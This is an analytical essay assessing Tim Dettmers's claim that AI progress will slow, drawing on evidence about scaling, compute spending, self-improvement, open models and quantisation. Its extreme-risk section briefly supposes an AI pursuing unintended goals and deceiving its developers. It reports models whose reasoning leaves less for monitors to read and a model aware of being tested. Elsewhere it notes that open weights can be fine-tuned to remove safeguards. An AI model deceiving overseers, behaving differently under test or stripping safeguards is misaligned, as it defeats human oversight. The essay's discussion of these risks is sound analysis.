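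Several people have proposed less dramatic explanations for the jump. The LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused computing power took effect together. If so, the jump is a one-off, and Dettmers's timetable could still be right. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that the held-out data set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens along the way.

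Pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Dettmers had some reason to find the scaling of 2025 unimpressive, since OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but he was wrong to infer that progress in general was levelling off. Nor does a large improvement in loss guarantee an equal gain in capability. When loss improved sharply in 2026, METR found no jump in capability scores as large.

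The size of recent training runs is the evidence that fits Dettmers's argument least well. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, often far fewer. At Fu's 20% utilization, 100,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in about two months, so runs of that size are far from physically infeasible. Kaplan attributes recent progress more to better algorithms than to larger runs.

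If Raschka is right, the progress made in 2026 is only weak evidence that scaling has a long future. It is stronger evidence against Dettmers's claim that there is not much left to improve in software, and it supports his remark that a company might "innovate beyond scale". Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training computation instead of dates, which would largely show how much of the improvement came from scale.

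### Rising costs and short supply

Spending data contradict Dettmers's claim that progress used to come at roughly linear cost. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of training the largest models grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016, including years when he thinks GPUs were still improving. More recently, Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's grew threefold a year. These totals include serving customers and running experiments, so spending on training may have grown more slowly.

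The correction both weakens and strengthens Dettmers's argument. Costs were already growing exponentially and the companies kept paying, so exponential costs alone do not show that scaling is near its limit. But spending of $40 billion a year that quadruples annually would reach $41 trillion in five years, more than the annual output of the United States. That growth has to slow within a few years even if chips keep improving.

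Falling prices partly make up for this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an Epoch AI report which found that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. Epoch AI put the rate at about 13-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 annually. Both figures apply to matching existing performance, whereas Dettmers is concerned with the resources needed to exceed it. Still, they mean that a fixed stock of chips becomes more useful every year.

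The stock is not fixed either. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than in 2023 and not enough to meet demand. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Memory is a likely bottleneck, given the rising price of high-bandwidth memory that Ma and Patterson recorded. Dettmers was right to insist that AI depends on manufactured hardware. But a shortage of hardware does not mean that the technology has stopped improving, and it gives manufacturers a strong reason to expand.

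### Diminishing returns and self-improvement

Dettmers rejects runaway self-improvement because, he argues, each further step takes exponentially more resources. But an AI system that improves AI software also adds to those resources. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Runaway self-improvement therefore depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder.

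Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in work for the research group Forethought, express this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the doubling before. If the effort available per month also doubles with each doubling of efficiency, each one takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. At r = 1.2 each doubling takes 11% less time than the last, and at r = 0.7 it takes 35% more. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

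| r | Effort for each doubling, relative to the last | Fifth doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 20 months | 27 years |

Returns diminish in every row, with each step taking more effort than the last, as Dettmers says. Yet progress speeds up in the first row and slows greatly in the third, so his principle is compatible with either outcome.

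The model makes assumptions of its own. AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking, so doubling their number may not double useful effort. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss the related risk that automated researchers with small experiment budgets could miss breakthroughs that only pay off at large scale, such as the transformer. The value of r also won't stay constant, because it should fall as the good ideas run out. One can read Dettmers's claims about near-optimal software as a prediction that it will fall soon.

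Some evidence supports him. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's best public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, changes to the models and training methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of only 3.7, while better data cut it by a factor of 12. Patel and Han warn that the data gain may be smaller for large models, and that the main value of the model changes was to make bigger runs possible, often by relieving limits on memory and bandwidth. But Dettmers does not discuss data as a source of software progress, and AI could plausibly speed up improvements in data. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that many past improvements in data came from trying things and measuring the result, which suits automated researchers.

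It is harder to tell whether AI is already accelerating AI research. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, and many people credit its coding agents. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI's progress on the same capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, before agents were good enough to help much. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This is a good reason not to treat faster progress as proof of self-improvement, but it does not explain why OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall so quickly in 2026.

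AI companies expect the effect to matter. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research, and has postponed pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model by at least six weeks. That delay is expensive, so the concern is probably sincere, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether r is above or below 1. Forethought's researchers note that AI companies hold the data needed to find out, and argue for publishing it.

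### Consequences for extreme risk

Dettmers's essay is reassuring about catastrophic risk only if dangerous capabilities never arrive. He gives no reason to think a very capable system would be safe or that its developers could control it. Someone who accepts his account of chips but expects software to keep improving has little reason to be reassured.

Arguments about loss of control depend only on the possibility of a system that pursues something its developers did not intend and is good enough at planning, deception or hacking to get away with it. Such a system could be somewhat better than the best people at these tasks and never improve further. It also would not need to do physical work such as sewing T-shirts. Epoch AI has already shown that GLM 5.3, an openly available model, can build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

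How far such systems can scale is a separate question from how well people can supervise them. OpenAI has found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan has preliminary evidence to the contrary. In Anthropic's automated tests, Fable 5.2 had a lower misbehaviour score (2.67) than the small Haiku 5.5 model (3.19), but it also showed the most awareness of being tested.

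If Dettmers is right that progress will slow, developers and governments will have valuable extra time to work on these problems. But physical limits on chips offer less protection if most progress comes from software. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for their main duties on frontier models at 10^26 training operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it.

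## Cheap, open and widely used AI as the alternative

Dettmers expects AI to matter a lot even without AGI. He compares it to computers and the internet, whose value came from diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary work. He thinks using AI only for programming would achieve little, because more software hardly helps where existing software is good enough. He recommends that companies try AI everywhere and keep using it where it works.

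Dettmers sees China trying to spread useful AI while American labs bet that the best model will take the whole market. He says China judges a model by whether it raises productivity at a reasonable cost, and a "good enough" model usually does. He notes that China subsidizes applications that use AI and that its population is quick to adopt them. He calls the American approach short-sighted, particularly if models stop improving, and predicts that organizations that mainly pursue superintelligence will lose to those that spread useful AI.

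### The frontier labs' advantage

Dettmers names three developments that could quickly devalue the labs' data centers: research that improves models without more hardware, a switch to other chips such as Huawei's Ascend, and better software for serving open-weight models. The last is closest to his own expertise. Tokens are cheap only when many users share a GPU. A frontier model is spread over many GPUs, and its operator needs a steady stream of requests to keep them busy while data moves between them. OpenAI has enough users for that, but a company that hosts an open model for its own staff does not, so it pays more per token. Dettmers thinks this is why open models have had less impact than people expected. He believes better software than vLLM and SGLang, the standard open-source serving programs, would let anyone run a 300-billion-parameter model as efficiently as the frontier labs run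 theirs.

Software can hide network delays, but a small operator still has fewer users to share each read of the model's weights, so it will stay at some disadvantage to a large one on the same hardware. Hosting companies offer a way around this by pooling the customers of many small firms.

The opposing view is that capability drives both use and revenue. An agent that finishes a job is worth far more than one that nearly finishes it, so a small lead in capability can decide which one a customer buys. A tool also has to work before it can spread. No subsidy could have spread coding agents through the economy in 2022, because they did not work yet. On this view, companies competing to build the best model create the products that others later make cheap, and the income from those products pays for the next model.

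### How far open models trail

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has evidence for both sides. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open. The best open model was three points behind the leader at 60% of the price. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

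The gap between open and closed models varies by task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, debuted at the top of a website coding ranking and nearly tied with OpenAI's Sol on terminal tasks. But it was 92 Elo points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on professional knowledge work, which means graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. Open models also struggle with very long documents. In a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%.

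Usage data support Dettmers's argument better. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. But OpenRouter counts tokens and requests, not revenue, and its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, yet open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Developers named infrastructure costs (27%) as an obstacle more often than poor model performance (17%), which fits Dettmers's view that open models lack good serving software. Still, many customers pay more for closed models that are only months ahead of cheaper ones, so they evidently value even a short lead.

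### Chinese labs and American chips

Dettmers cited Moonshot and Z.ai as proof that a lab does not need many resources to reach the frontier, and said he preferred Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 for coding. But a year later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to overseas computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it is late, partly because American labs have become better at stopping rivals from distilling their models. A US rule that took effect on 19 November, restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, could delay it further.

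Chinese labs have had more hardware than export controls might suggest. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that Kimi K3 drew an American agency's attention to how Chinese firms legally rent NVIDIA chips abroad. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, enough power for roughly a million H100s with their servers and cooling.

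These reports undermine Dettmers's claim about small players but support his premise that computation is physical. They do not refute his point about Ascend chips, which he recommended only for inference. He can also cite GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that Z.ai released in November. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. But Z.ai is also building a 3-trillion-parameter model and has relied partly on American models to train it, so the contrast between a pragmatic China and an America obsessed with scale is too simple.

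### Weights that nobody can recall

If a closed model turns out to help criminals, its developer can block the requests, ban the users or withdraw the model. The developer of an open model can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, which QLoRA and similar methods have made cheap. The Firefox attacks built with GLM 5.3 show that the danger is already practical. Licences may restrain a company, but an anonymous attacker can ignore them.

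Nathan Lambert, who helped build Ai2's open OLMo models and interviewed Dettmers for Interconnects, gives reasons to accept the risk. In a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), he argued that openness supports the science on which safety depends, and asked how anyone can trust one group to govern such a powerful technology. Outside researchers can examine an open model in ways that a closed one does not allow, and sole control of AI by a few companies would also be dangerous. But a harmful release would still be irreversible. Lambert's argument is strongest for models whose abilities are already widespread, and it weakens as models become more dangerous. It is a good argument against a general ban, but developers would still need to test each model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

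Dettmers argues for open models on the grounds of access, cost and privacy. In his AGI essay, he discusses them as a commercial threat to the frontier labs and does not address the problem of recall.

### SERA, a cheap coding agent

Dettmers's team built SERA, a coding agent that Ai2 released in January 2026, to show what a small group can do. They started with 32 GPUs. Companies usually train such agents either by reinforcement learning, which needs many isolated environments where the agent's code can run, or on artificial bugs that they check with software tests. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) used neither method.

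Their method uses a strong "teacher" model to produce examples for a smaller one:

1. The program picks a function from a working codebase and tells the teacher that it has a certain kind of bug, drawn from a list of 51. The bug may not exist. The teacher explores the code and changes something anyway, often tidying the code or improving its documentation. The result is a patch, a list of lines to add and delete.
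2. The teacher turns its work into a written request for that change, like the issues that programmers post on GitHub.
3. Starting again from the original code, the teacher sees only the written request and tries to make the change a second time.
4. The program calculates what share of the first patch's lines also appear in the second. If the first patch has ten lines and the second reproduces six, the overlap is 0.6, which passes a threshold of 0.5.

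The smaller model then learns from the teacher's trajectories, which are the full records of its reasoning, searches and edits. No step runs tests, so the method works on any codebase. The team produced more than 200,000 trajectories from 121 codebases.

The overlap check made little difference. With up to 7,400 examples, models trained on unverified attempts did about as well as those trained on perfect matches, and the team used unverified attempts for its best model. But removing the teacher's written reasoning cut the score from 41% to 23%. At this stage the small model seems to learn how to turn a request into a sequence of steps, even from examples whose final code is wrong. Shen and colleagues caution that correct examples may become necessary once a model has learned this.

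They tested SERA on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues that an agent solves by making failing tests pass without breaking others. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 49.5% with a 32,000-token context window and 54.2% with a 64,000-token one. The model it started from, Alibaba's Qwen 3-32B, solved 24.4% at the shorter length. Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight model of similar size, solved 50.0% at the shorter length and 59.1% at the longer one. Training SERA to beat earlier agents whose code and data were fully open took 40 GPU days and cost $2,000. Training it to match Devstral-Small-2 at the shorter length costs about $9,000. The team estimates that reaching the same performance costs 26 times as much with a reinforcement-learning system and 57 times as much with an earlier method based on artificial bugs.

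Dettmers cares most about specialization. A company can train SERA on private code that no frontier lab has seen, without sending the code to anyone. The team tested this on three public projects, using 8,000 trajectories and $1,300 for each. The specialized model scored higher than its teacher on Django (52.2% to 51.2%) and Sympy (51.1% to 48.9%), but lower on Sphinx (37.1% to 43.5%). The two wins are within the margin of error. The base model had also probably seen all three projects in training, so the test is weak evidence of how well specialization works on private code.

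SERA supports Dettmers's view that good research can replace a lot of hardware, but only up to a point. The $2,000 does not include the cost of training Qwen or Z.ai's teacher model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a student can rarely do much better than its teacher, and that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve frontier models. Cheap specialization therefore depends on someone else paying to train strong general models and releasing them.

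### Open Source Week and 1.5 bits

In September 2026, Dettmers's university lab announced a week of free software releases. In *dlab Open Source Week*, Dettmers (2026) argued that the releases show academic research has a future. When he asked a class of 150 students whether they feared not finding a job, about 80% raised their hands. He thinks university labs will do the most exciting work of the next decade because limited resources force them to choose better problems.

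Among his boldest claims, Dettmers reports running a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a Mac at 1.5 bits per weight and 450 tokens a second. At that precision the weights take up 6.6 GB, compared with 70 GB at 16 bits. The model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion weights per token, or 0.56 GB, so generating 450 tokens a second means reading about 250 GB from memory each second. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip can read up to 546 GB a second, so the speed is plausible. At 16 bits the same speed would require 2,700 GB a second, which no Mac can provide.

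He also says a 125-billion-parameter model runs on one 24 GB graphics card. If the card holds the whole model, each weight can use only about 1.5 bits. The weights would then take up 23.4 GB, leaving very little room for the user's conversation. A 550-billion-parameter model fits more easily on a 128 GB machine, since it needs 103 GB at 1.5 bits per weight. Programs can also keep part of a model outside fast memory. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one that runs a 1.5-terabyte model with only 25 GB of memory, but slowly.

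It is harder to establish whether the compressed models are still good. Dettmers calls the 35-billion-parameter model's output high-quality. Yet his 2022 study found that 4 bits is almost always best for a given amount of memory, which implies that a 48-billion-parameter model at 4 bits should beat the 125-billion one at 1.5. But that study rounded the weights after training, while newer methods let a model adapt to coarse weights as it trains. Researchers disagree about how well this works. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) contrasts reports of almost no loss with Kumar's finding of substantial damage below 6 bits. Other groups are also trying coarse weights. Prism ML's *Ternary-Bonsai-2.5-27B-GGUF*, for example, has 27 billion weights that can each take only three values, which requires at least 1.58 bits per weight.

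These results partly fit the trade-off between memory and speed that Dettmers described in his AGI essay. Chips have no circuits for 1.5-bit arithmetic, so the computer must first unpack the weights into a wider format. Unpacking barely slows the model for a single user because the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle, but it is a real burden in a data center that serves hundreds of people at once. The results fit less well with his claim that further improvements would be trivial, since going from 4 bits to 1.5 shrinks a model 2.7-fold, more than the step from 8 to 4 did. If quality holds up, that is a large gain for anyone with a desktop computer, although little room remains to go below 1.5 bits.

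The way his lab wrote the Mac software also fits poorly with his earlier argument that even a superintelligence could not improve inference software by much. In September he described giving an agent one command to optimize the low-level code and leaving it to work alone.

Dettmers's other main claim that week is that his lab's autonomous research system beats those of Google and Sakana AI while running without an internet connection. For example, he asked it to find a new problem in bioinformatics. Within two hours it had improved on the best simple methods and found faults in researchers' evaluation data, though it did not beat the best methods overall. Dettmers chose bioinformatics because he knew little about it, so he is also a poor judge of the results.

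### His record, and his own use of agents

Dettmers's earlier forecasts about open models and coding were too pessimistic. In the 2024 interview with Interconnects, he said there would be no open models at the level of GPT-5, which did not yet exist, and doubted that Meta would release Llama 4 openly, but it did. By September 2026 the best open model was five points behind the closed leader on Epoch AI's capability index. The leader had scored at least 155 by then, so the open model had reached GPT-5's score of 150. He was right that Chinese models were already very competitive.

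He also told Interconnects that he found AI "pretty useless for code" and that "we don't need much better models", only better ways of working with them. In January 2026 he published "Use Agents or Be Left Behind?", in which he called for agents to write more than 90% of code and text. By then he had spent eight months working mainly with Claude Code, a product of the frontier lab Anthropic, even though he champions open source. Better workflows helped, but so did much better models, and his experience is good evidence that people use AI more as it becomes more capable.

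The essay is more careful than its title. Dettmers spent three years in industrial automation in Germany, where he learned to time each step of a job before automating it. By this test, agents were worth using for grant proposals, which he can now draft in about an hour and a half, but not for email. He spent more than 100 hours on a system to sort messages and write replies, then rebuilt it around a faster interface. When he timed himself, Gmail was still quicker, because he had to read and correct whatever the agent wrote. Even if the system had saved ten seconds per message, he would have needed to process 36,000 messages to recover 100 hours of work. He considers the failure useful practice for later attempts.

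Dettmers sees no conflict between relying on agents and doubting AGI, because agents can be very useful without meeting his definition of it. They also depend on a limited supply of hardware. In the 2026 podcast episode *The best model for your team?*, Dettmers said his own token use was doubling about every ten days. At that rate it would grow almost 100-billion-fold in a year, so it has to slow down soon. He expects tokens to become scarce if hardware stops improving, and their price to rise after falling a little further. In an early sign of this, DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August 2026, which Mozilla records as the first increase in an open model's list price. Over the previous 45 months, however, the lowest price for a model of GPT-4's quality had fallen about 60-fold.
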